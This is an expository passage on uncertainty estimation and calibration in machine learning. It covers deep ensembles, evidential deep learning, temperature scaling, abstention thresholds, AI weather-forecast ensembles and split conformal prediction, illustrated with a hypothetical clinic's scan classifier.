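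The best-known evidence for ensembles comes from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. Each ensemble had ten members. For each of the 80 combinations, they measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table gives the median error over the corrupted versions and the upper quartile, which the worst quarter reached or exceeded. Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a network's confidence with a single constant.

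| Method | CIFAR-10, median / upper quartile | ImageNet, median / upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 |

Dropout did about as well as the ensemble on typical CIFAR-10 corruptions, but the ensemble did much better on severe ones. Temperature scaling worked well on uncorrupted images but helped much less as corruption increased. Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do better only because they have more parameters. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from its first five members.

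The ranking varied by dataset. On small images of handwritten digits, variational inference performed best under heavy shifts, but Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on ImageNet and left it out of their comparison on advertising data because it performed poorly. On the advertising data, the ensemble's upper-quartile calibration error was 0.141, slightly worse than the single network's 0.135. Every method got worse as the data moved further from the training set. In a test on bacterial DNA, the researchers mixed sequences from 60 unfamiliar classes with sequences from the 10 classes the models had learned. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct.

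Gillis and Trappenberg cite later findings that newer networks are often better calibrated before any correction, and that ensembles have less of an advantage once developers calibrate the individual members. They also recommend comparing methods using the same amount of computing, since an ensemble of five takes five times as much training as a single network.

### Why ensemble members make the same mistakes

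Suppose the clinic trains five models, each wrong on 8% of scans. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about 0.45% of scans. If all five failed on the same scans, the vote would still be wrong on 8%, and the models would agree every time.

Real ensembles lie between these extremes because their members have so much in common. Suppose five networks are trained on the same 300 scans. If a rare form of the disease is missing from those scans, none of the networks sees it in training, and if a doctor mislabelled some of the scans, all five learn from the wrong labels. The networks also share a design, so if the software shrinks every scan to a low resolution before they receive it, a small lesion disappears for all of them. Different random starting values change only which solution training finds with that data and design.

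A formula for numerical predictions shows what this does to the benefit of a larger ensemble. If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average of $M$ members has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.6 between members, averaging five members reduces the variance to 68% of a single model's, and averaging fifty reduces it only to 61%. Adding more members cannot bring it below 60%. This calculation doesn't cover mistakes that all the members make in the same direction, because averaging does not reduce them.

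Developers can make an ensemble's members more varied, for instance by training each on a different random resample of the scans. Heiss and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to do this, since each resample leaves out some data. Ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, also change how much the members disagree, and developers mostly choose these settings without considering disagreement. The size of the ensemble's epistemic estimate therefore depends partly on settings chosen for other reasons. Large disagreement is good evidence that the data leave the answer open, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the data settle it.

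### Distance from the training data

The variance of the Gaussian process rose with distance from the observation, which showed where the model was ignorant without comparing the predictions of several models. Several methods apply this idea to a neural network's *features*, the numbers that its last hidden layer computes from an input. They need only one pass through one network. *Deep deterministic uncertainty* (DDU) fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the features of each class in the training data and checks whether the features of a new input fall in a dense or an empty region. A related method measures the distance from those features to the centre of each class. The *spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process* (SNGP) replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

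All of these methods depend on the network giving different features to dissimilar inputs, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. A network trained to separate diseased from healthy scans can discard any detail that didn't help it predict the training labels. If a rare form of the disease is visible only in such a detail, its features may be so close to those of healthy scans that the distance method doesn't flag it. DDU and SNGP therefore constrain the network during training so that distances between features roughly reflect distances between inputs. Even with this constraint, a slight difference between scans produces only a slight difference in their features.

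These methods mainly serve *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Some of these inputs have no correct answer among the model's classes, such as a photograph of a knee sent to a chest-scan model, and the system should reject them. Others, such as a chest scan from a new scanner, do have a correct answer, and the model may well find it. A detector that flagged every scan from the new scanner would correctly identify the shift, but it would also send all of those patients to the radiologist, possibly for no reason.

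*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on this task using the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. "Near" pictures resemble the training categories but don't belong to them, and "far" pictures are plainly different. The *credal wrapper* in the last row also uses an ensemble, but it keeps the range of the members' probabilities instead of only their average.

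| Method | ImageNet, near / far | CIFAR-10, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 / 0.779 | 0.872 / 0.912 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 / 0.780 | 0.838 / 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 / 0.821 | 0.868 / 0.901 |
| SNGP | 0.752 / 0.767 | 0.847 / 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.681 / 0.798 | 0.899 / 0.935 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 / 0.820 | 0.901 / 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 / 0.828 | 0.918 / 0.952 |

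Ensembles still perform well, particularly when the score uses the range of the members' answers. But the plain single network does better than its reputation suggests, and adding dropout doesn't improve it here. This doesn't contradict the 2019 results for dropout, because a method can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without ranking unfamiliar pictures any better. The SNGP result is harder to reconcile with earlier claims. Gillis and Trappenberg, relying on its developers' paper, describe it as one of the strongest single-network methods, yet it scored below the plain network in all four comparisons. An outside team may fail to get the best results from a method, but an independent comparison that tests every method under the same conditions should still count as stronger evidence than a method's first publication.

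The ranking of the methods also depends on the data. DDU beat the ensemble on pictures far from CIFAR-10 but was much worse than a single network on pictures close to ImageNet. The ImageNet networks were fine-tuned from published weights, which may have left the ensemble's members more alike than networks trained from scratch.

An AUROC of 0.82 is also weaker than it may seem. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scans follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of the familiar scans would catch only about half of the unfamiliar ones. If 10 of every 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, the clinic would review about 99 familiar scans to catch 5 unfamiliar ones and would miss the other 5.

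Hofman and colleagues also tested whether epistemic scores help to choose which examples to label, their supposed natural use. On a synthetic tabular dataset, a deep ensemble's accuracy averaged 0.857 over the labelling rounds when it chose examples by total uncertainty, but only 0.783 when it used epistemic uncertainty. A single network given randomly chosen examples reached 0.875. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble reached 0.843 with either score, against 0.794 for the single network with random choices, but they attribute most of that gain to the ensemble being a better classifier. The argument for labelling where the models disagree may still be sound in principle, but on this evidence the available estimates are often too poor to deliver the benefit.

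### Evidential deep learning

*Evidential deep learning* is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single pass through one network, without measuring distances. Where an ordinary classifier gives a single probability of disease, such as 0.3, an evidential classifier gives a distribution over possible probabilities. With two classes this is usually a Beta distribution, whose two parameters behave like counts of evidence for each class. Users interpret a low total count as high epistemic uncertainty. For example, counts of 3 for disease and 7 against give an average probability of 0.3 with a standard deviation of about 0.14, while counts of 300 and 700 give the same average with a standard deviation of about 0.014.

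The training data contain labels for disease but none for how much evidence the network should report. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that the usual training objectives don't make up for the missing labels. Some methods calculate the loss from the average probability. Counts of 3 and 7 then have the same loss as counts of 300 and 700, so the labels provide no basis for choosing between them. Other methods calculate the loss for every probability in the distribution and average those losses. With standard loss functions, any spread around the best probability can only increase that average, so a sufficiently flexible network does best by reporting no epistemic uncertainty, however few examples it has had.

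Developers prevent this with a *regulariser*, an extra term in the objective that penalises overly narrow distributions. Jürgens and colleagues show that the strength of this term, $\lambda$, in effect fixes a total budget of uncertainty for the training examples. The developer chooses this budget, which need not match how much the model has left to learn.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out the target for a wide class of these methods. For two classes, the usual flat prior and a true disease probability $p$, the ideal counts are

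$$1 + \frac{p}{\lambda} \quad\text{and}\quad 1 + \frac{1-p}{\lambda}.$$

The evidential target does not depend on the number of training examples. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a true probability of 0.3, it is a Beta distribution with parameters 31 and 71, which has a standard deviation of about 0.045. A clinic that simply counted the disease in 300 comparable scans would have a standard error of about 0.026. With 3 million scans, this would fall to 0.0003, while the target's standard deviation would still be 0.045. Strictly, the result describes a perfectly flexible network with unlimited data, but epistemic uncertainty should have disappeared under those conditions.

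Jürgens and colleagues tested the problem by simulation, with training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples. As a reference, they drew 100 fresh training sets, trained an ordinary network on each and recorded how much the predictions varied. Evidential networks trained with the averaged loss and no regulariser gave intervals that were far too narrow. The regulariser widened the intervals, but they still didn't match the reference, especially where there were no training data. With the loss based on the average probability, repeated runs on the same data could give very different evidence counts. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that the reference depends on the choice of network and training method. It would also be narrow for a network that made the same mistake on every training set. Even so, the evidential estimates largely fail to respond to the amount of data, as an estimate of what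 is left to learn should.

One defence of evidential methods is that their uncertainty scores can be useful even if only the ranking is correct. For example, a hospital needs only the ranking to send the most doubtful scans to a radiologist. Jürgens and colleagues concede that relative scores are enough for out-of-distribution detection, and Shen and colleagues agree that evidential methods are best understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of defence research, reports that evidential networks detected unfamiliar inputs in many applications and that accuracy rose when the system deferred on the most uncertain cases, although the tests used only simulated and academic data.

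The newer benchmark weakens this reply. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the original evidential method had an AUROC of 0.735 on near pictures and 0.743 on far ones. The single network did better on both, and also at picking out likely errors. Posterior networks, a variant that includes the number of training examples in its formula for evidence, scored 0.547 and 0.564. Shen and colleagues had already shown that the training objective of posterior networks is equivalent to that of other evidential methods, so including the number of examples in the formula doesn't remove the problem. They propose training several models on resampled data and then teaching one evidential network to reproduce the variation among them. This restores a link to the data but brings back much of the training computation that evidential learning was meant to avoid.

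### What very large models can afford

The costs below are relative to one ordinary network and combine figures from Ovadia and colleagues with those from Gillis and Trappenberg.

| Method | Training | One prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | about 2× | one pass per sample | 2× |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1× | one pass per sample | 1× |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | 5× |
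| Last-layer Laplace | 1×, plus a fit afterwards | about 1× | slightly over 1× |
| SNGP or DDU | slightly over 1× | about 1× | slightly over 1× |

The clinic's network is small, so training it five times costs little. A full ensemble is impractical for a model that takes months and a great deal of money to train once. Dropout avoids the extra training, but it runs the network many times for each answer, which takes a lot of compute in a service with millions of users. SNGP and DDU take little compute to run, but they constrain the network during training, so it is too late to use them on a model that has already been trained.

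The remaining options add a small part to a finished model. Developers can apply the Laplace approximation to the last layer, measure distances between the existing features, or attach several small output layers to one shared network. Sharing saves money because the ensemble members have fewer separate parameters, but this also makes them disagree less. A study cited by Gillis and Trappenberg found that BatchEnsemble, which gives each member only a slight adjustment of common parameters, produced nearly identical members. In Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, an ensemble whose members shared their early layers had an AUROC of 0.50 on both near and far pictures, so its disagreement was no better than chance at distinguishing familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

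Fine-tuning several copies of one large model is a more promising compromise. Heiss and colleagues tested their two-constant correction on ensembles of fine-tuned language models, using predictions from an existing collection. Five corrected members sometimes did better than fifty with the usual correction, so a small ensemble that needs less compute may be enough. However, copies of a single pretrained model start with the same gaps and errors, and fine-tuning on a small dataset may leave most of them unchanged. Disagreement among the copies therefore mainly reflects uncertainty that the fine-tuning data did not resolve, and much less the errors from the original training.

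All of these additions need access to the model's parameters or features. A hospital that uses a commercial language model over the internet usually has access to neither. It can ask the same question several times and compare the answers, but those answers all come from a single set of parameters.

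## Calibration and the decision to abstain

Whichever method produces a confidence score of 0.9, the clinic has to find out whether such answers are right nine times in ten. It must also decide which scans the model should leave to a radiologist. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence agrees with the observed frequency, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

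$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ is the model's confidence.

### Measuring calibration

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so developers group answers of similar confidence into bins. A *reliability diagram* plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may be based on only three answers.

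The *expected calibration error* (ECE) takes the size of the bins into account. For $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the accuracy in a bin and conf is the average confidence. Suppose the clinic's model answers 200 test scans with an average confidence of 0.98 and gets 194 right, or 97%. It answers the other 100 with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 82 right. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.08, and the weighted average is about 0.03. Where the worst case matters more than the average, developers can report the largest gap instead, here 0.08.

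### Calibrated and useless

We can also assess calibration by comparing the predicted risk of disease with how often disease occurs. Suppose the clinic tries three hypothetical models on its 300 test scans, 30 of which show disease. A *constant model* gives every patient a 10% risk. It is perfectly calibrated because 10% of the patients are ill, but it doesn't help the doctor tell which patients are more likely to be ill.

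A *two-level model* gives 50 scans a risk of 50%, and 25 of those patients are ill. It gives the other 250 a risk of 2%, and 5 of those patients are ill. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but it separates a small high-risk group from a large low-risk group. An *underconfident model* gives all 30 ill patients a risk of 60% and all 270 healthy patients a risk of 40%. Its discrimination is perfect because every ill patient scores above every healthy one, but its probabilities are far from the observed frequencies of 100% and 0%.

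A *scoring rule* grades probabilities against outcomes. The best-known one for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for disease and 0 for health:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. The Brier score is *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If that probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is

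$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. Exaggeration and false modesty both make it worse. The *log score*, which many classifiers minimise in training, is proper too. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so it penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Giving an ill patient a risk of 1% costs 4.6 (with natural logarithms), twice as much as giving 10%. The corresponding Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.81.

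ECE isn't proper in this sense, because a model can get a perfect result by giving everyone the average risk.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.090 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.058 |
| Underconfident | 0.40 | 0.160 |

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. For models like these, with only a few distinct probabilities, it equals a penalty for miscalibration, plus the variance of the outcomes (0.09 here), minus a reward for separating patients with different risks. The reward is 0.032 for the two-level model. For the underconfident model it is 0.09, the largest possible, but the miscalibration penalty is 0.16.

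The underconfident model therefore has the worst Brier score of the three, although it is the easiest to repair. The clinic only needs to replace 60% with a number near 100% and 40% with a number near zero. This kind of correction can't help the constant model, because any correction based only on the predicted probability will still give every patient the same probability.

### Temperature scaling

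The usual way to correct a neural network's calibration is *temperature scaling*. A classifier's last layer computes a raw score for each class, called a *logit*. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the usual conversion to probabilities. Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest log score on held-out examples and leave the network's own parameters unchanged.

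A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With two classes and $T = 2$, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.91 and a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.75. The same class still has the highest logit, so the model's answers don't change. With two classes, the order of the scans by confidence doesn't change either, so if the clinic sends the 50 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist, it will send the same 50 before and after the correction.

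Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular in 2017 after finding that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, while an older five-layer network had 4.9%. Temperature scaling cut the larger network's ECE to 1.3%. Across their image and text datasets, ECE before correction was typically between 4% and 10%.

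Guo and colleagues' explanation is that a large network can keep improving its training score by becoming more confident, even after it classifies nearly all the training examples correctly. In one run, the error rate on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% late in training, while the log score of the network's predicted probabilities on those pictures got worse. They also found higher calibration error in networks that were deeper, wider or less regularised, but they don't claim to have shown that these features cause it.

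More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Guo and colleagues tried *matrix scaling*, which replaces the single temperature with a full table of adjustments between classes. For 100 classes, the table has about 10,000 parameters, and they had 5,000 pictures to fit them. The ECE of the 110-layer network rose to 25.5%, worse than with no correction. The clinic has 100 calibration scans, perhaps 10 of them diseased, so it has good reason to fit only one or two parameters.

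It is less clear whether modern networks are still overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined newer model families before and after temperature scaling, because a model's overall confidence can hide other differences in calibration. The most recent families it tested were among the best calibrated. A neural network that has produced daily weather forecasts since 2025 is overconfident about some quantities and underconfident about others. A developer therefore can't infer the direction of the error from a network's size or age, and has to measure it.

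### Small samples and hidden groups

Measuring calibration takes more data than measuring accuracy. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 300 cases, spread evenly over the confidence range in ten bins of 30. In a bin where the true frequency is $c$, the observed frequency varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{c(1-c)/30}$, and the average absolute gap between the two frequencies is about 0.8 times that. Averaged over the ten bins, this gives an expected ECE of about 0.06, even though the model's true calibration error is zero. With 100 cases it is about 0.10, and with 3,000 it is still about 0.02.

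Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up the sizes of the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. An ECE of 0.05 from 300 evenly spread cases could therefore be due to chance and isn't evidence of miscalibration. To see how large an ECE chance alone would produce, a developer can generate artificial outcomes from the model's own probabilities many times and calculate the ECE each time.

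Most of the clinic's patients are healthy, so most disease scores should lie near zero, and the overall ECE will mainly reflect those easy cases. If only six scans score between 0.8 and 0.9, one unexpected outcome changes the observed frequency in that bin by 17 percentage points. Wider bins reduce this noise, but they can hide errors because overestimated and underestimated risks in the same bin can cancel out.

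Errors for different patient groups can cancel out in the same way. Suppose the model gives 100 patients a risk of 20%, and 20 of them are ill. Fifty of the patients are older, and 15 of those are ill (30%). The other 50 are younger, and 5 of those are ill (10%). The point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, but the score is too low for the older group and too high for the younger one. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because patients with equal scores before the correction have equal scores after it. The model needs to take age into account, or the clinic needs a separate correction for each group.

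Checking calibration separately for each group takes more data. If the clinic divides its 300 evenly spread cases into two equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.08 in each. Dividing them further by sex, scanner and form of disease soon leaves bins with one or two patients. A claim that a model is calibrated is therefore always a claim about particular groups, and the clinic should choose those groups before it looks at the results.

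### Deriving the abstention rule

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when confidence is too low. How low is too low depends on costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing, and a referral to a radiologist who is always right costs 0.1. If the model's confidence is $c$ and the model is calibrated, an answer is wrong with probability $1 - c$, so its expected cost is also $1 - c$. Answering is at least as good as referring when

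$$1 - c \le 0.1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c \ge 0.9.$$

The model should answer only when its confidence is at least 90%. Radiologists also make mistakes, and the clinic can include these in the penalty for a referral. If the radiologist is wrong on 3% of referred scans, the penalty is 0.13 and the threshold falls to 87%.

The rule gives very different results for the three invented models. The constant model answers "healthy" for everyone with 90% confidence, exactly at the threshold. Answering all 300 scans causes 30 errors, for a penalty of 30, and referring them all gives the same penalty. The two-level model answers 250 scans with 98% confidence and makes 5 errors, and its 50 referrals add another 5, for a total penalty of 10. Both models are perfectly calibrated and would be right on 90% of scans if they answered every one, but the constant model's penalty is three times as large.

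The underconfident model is never more than 60% confident, so the clinic refers every scan and again incurs a loss of 30, although all the model's answers would have been right. Recalibration would reduce this loss to zero. Overconfidence also causes losses: if answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 80% of the time, each one incurs an average loss of 0.2, twice that of a referral.

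In medicine, a missed disease and a false alarm are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed disease has a loss of 1, a false alarm 0.2 and a referral 0.1. For a patient with disease probability $p$, the expected loss is $p$ for the answer "healthy" and $0.2(1-p)$ for the answer "diseased". To minimize expected loss, the clinic should accept "healthy" when $p$ is at most 0.1, accept "diseased" when $p$ is at least 0.5, and refer every scan in between to a radiologist. A single confidence threshold can't implement this rule, because the clinic accepts "diseased" at 50% confidence but refers a scan when the model is 85% confident that the patient is healthy ($p = 0.15$).

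### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows how well a model's confidence scores can guide abstention, before anyone has decided how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. The developer sorts the test cases from most to least confident, then plots the error rate among the answered cases (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage). For prediction intervals, "coverage" instead means the share of intervals that contain the true value.

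The two models described earlier are each wrong on 24 of the 300 test scans, but only one has scores that help identify its errors. If the scores ranked every error below every correct answer, the risk would be zero up to 92% coverage and then rise to 8% at full coverage. Referring 50 scans reduces coverage to 83%. The model with informative scores then makes 4 errors on the remaining 250 scans, a risk of 1.6%. The other model's risk stays near 8% at every coverage.

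If each error counts as a loss of 1 and each referral as a loss of 0.1, referring 50 scans reduces the total loss from 24 to 9 for the model with informative scores. For the model with uninformative scores, it raises the total from 24 to about 25, because the referred scans contain errors at the average rate of 8%, and a referral reduces the loss only when the chance of error is above 10%.

The clinic can set its threshold without calibrated scores if it has enough labelled cases like its future ones, because the curve depends only on how the scores rank the cases. It can keep lowering the threshold until the next group of answers has an error rate above 10%. But with only 24 errors spread along the whole curve, the clinic can locate that point only roughly, and a change in patients or equipment can move it. Calibrated probabilities let the clinic recalculate the threshold when costs change,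 or use different costs for different patients.

### Weather forecasts

Calibration is easiest to establish in weather forecasting, because forecasters make new predictions every day for thousands of places and soon learn what happened at all of them, whatever they predicted. The clinic, by comparison, gets only 20 confirmed outcomes a week.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run an AI system, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, since 1 July 2025. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) describes a neural network with 229 million parameters that produces 50 varied forecasts and a control forecast. If 15 of the 50 predict a storm, the probability of a storm is 30%. These forecasts come from one trained network, unlike those of a deep ensemble. The network receives slightly different starting conditions and different random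 noise for each forecast.

The network's training objective is based on a proper scoring rule for whole distributions, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the wind speed will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the speed that occurs, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 1 when the observed speed is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "will the wind speed be at most $z$?", added up over every value of $z$.

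To check calibration, forecasters rank each observed value among the 50 predicted ones. If the observation behaves like one more member of the ensemble, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 positions, and it falls between the lowest and highest forecasts 49 times out of 51, or about 96% of the time. If observations fall outside that range more often than expected, the forecasts are too similar to one another and therefore overconfident. Forecasters also compare the *spread*, the standard deviation of the forecasts, with the typical error of their average. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) argues that neither kind of check is sufficient. For example, forecasts that are too high in some conditions and too low in others can produce ranks that look even overall.

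AIFS ENS is underconfident about much of the upper atmosphere. Lang and Magnusson report that its forecasts there were up to 25% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but its spread was larger than its errors for a range of variables. They suspect that its starting conditions vary too much, because ECMWF chose the amount of variation for the physics-based model, which makes larger errors. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows that the spread is also too large for temperature at a pressure of 850 hPa, roughly 1.5 km up, in forecasts two to eight days ahead.

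Nearer the ground, the results depend on the quantity being forecast. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) reports that AIFS ENS reduced the CRPS for temperature two metres above the ground by up to 15% compared with the physics-based ensemble. The spread of AIFS ENS also matched its errors more closely five days ahead, although this comparison used averages over large areas and ECMWF's own reconstruction of the weather.

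The results for wind are much less favourable, and they come from outside ECMWF. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared wind forecasts from both systems with measurements at 9,246 weather stations from 13 September to 30 November 2025, which gave up to 730,000 pairs of forecast and outcome for each number of days ahead. Stations near each other have similar weather, so the number of independent cases is much smaller, but this is still far more evidence than the clinic could collect.

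Both systems were strongly overconfident about wind, and the CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. This may be partly because the AI system predicts wind on a grid with points about 30 km apart, against 9 km for the physics-based one, while a station measures it at a single spot. In an earlier ECMWF test, covering February to September 2024, the AI system did better than the physics-based one on wind in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran point out that this test used a different period and different stations.

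Kocsis and Baran then corrected the forecasts with a method similar to temperature scaling. For each station and each number of days ahead, they used the previous 60 days to fit four constants, two to adjust the average forecast and two for the spread. This also addresses the problem of hidden groups, since each station gets its own correction. Sixty days were enough, but 30 days gave unstable results for forecasts more than ten days ahead. A more flexible method had too many parameters to fit for single stations, so they pooled the stations into 100 clusters. Both corrections greatly reduced the overconfidence and removed most of the difference between the AI and physics-based systems.

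The study's real counterpart to the constant model is a *climatological* forecast, which ignores the current state of the atmosphere and treats the station's last 50 measurements as the possible outcomes. Its intervals contained the observed wind speed almost exactly as often as they should. Yet the corrected forecasts had a significantly better CRPS up to 11 days ahead, because they gave narrower ranges on days when the weather was predictable. Both systems' uncorrected forecasts did worse than the climatological forecast, even though they used far more information.

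Frequent checking lets forecasters correct such faults, but the corrections can have side effects. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2024 upgrade to the physics-based system that increased the spread near the ground and, together with other changes, improved the CRPS of one-day-ahead wind forecasts in the northern winter by 12%. Some individual forecasts then became rather extreme, so ECMWF expects to reduce the spread again.

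Even in weather forecasting, rare events provide little evidence about calibration. In April 2025, Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event, but Lang and Magnusson found that both predicted too little rain and that the AI system, AIFS ENS, fell further short. One storm can't show whether forecasts that give such rainfall a 5% chance come true 5% of the time. Checking that would take hundreds of similar forecasts in separate weather situations, but ECMWF replaced this version of AIFS ENS on 12 May 2026, less than a year after its launch.

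## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

The clinic's 100 calibration scans are too few to show that its model's probabilities are right across the whole range from 0 to 1, but they can support *conformal prediction*, which replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct answer at least as often as the user requires, such as 95% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, because the method then returns larger sets. However, it holds only on average over patients, and it assumes that future patients resemble the calibration patients.

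### From scores to sets

The most widely used version, *split conformal prediction*, needs a trained model and some labelled calibration cases that were not used to train it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) set out the steps in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the user will accept and $n$ the number of calibration cases.

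1. Give each calibration case a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
3. For a new case, calculate the same score for every possible answer, and put each answer that scores no higher than the threshold into the set.

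With 100 scans and a 95% target, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96. If the 96th score is 0.70, every answer with a probability of at least 0.30 enters the set. A scan with a disease probability of 0.1 gets the set {healthy}, and one with 0.9 gets {diseased}. A scan with 0.4 gets both answers, so the clinic sends it to a radiologist. This works as an abstention rule, but the threshold comes from a coverage target rather than from weighing the harm of errors against the burden of referrals.

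A 90% target would be of little use to this clinic because its model's single answers are already right for 92% of scans. The threshold would probably fall below 0.5, and a scan with a disease probability of 0.5 would then get an empty set. Developers can avoid empty sets by always including the most probable answer, which can only raise coverage.

For numerical predictions, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the true value. The set is then an interval that extends by the threshold on either side of a new prediction, so all the intervals have the same width. To get wider intervals for harder cases, developers can divide each distance by an estimate of the model's uncertainty for that case, such as the spread of an ensemble, and multiply the threshold by the estimate for each new case.

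The choice of score doesn't affect the guarantee, but it largely determines whether the sets are useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that random scores would produce random sets of answers, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which the cases could have arrived is equally probable. Independent cases from one distribution are exchangeable, so the i.i.d. assumption is sufficient but slightly stronger than necessary.

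Add the new patient's scan to the 100 calibration scans and suppose that we know its correct answer. The model did not learn from any of these 101 scans, so their scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The new patient's set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is no higher than the 96th calibration score, which happens when the new score ranks 96th or lower among the 101. The probability is 96/101, or 95.05%. In general,

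$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{the set contains the correct answer}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Ties can only raise coverage. The argument uses ranks alone, so the model's probabilities can be wrong in any way at all.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters most for small samples. Without it, the 90% quantile of 10 scores is the ninth score, which gives an average coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The corrected rule uses the tenth, which gives 91%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives this shortfall for any sample size. With 100 cases, the shortfall is less than one percentage point.

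### How many calibration cases are enough

With too few cases, the rule gives a position higher than the number of scores. For a 95% target and 18 cases, the position is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. With only 18 scores, the threshold is infinite and every set includes every answer. Coverage is then 100%, but the sets contain no information. The clinic needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases to avoid this.

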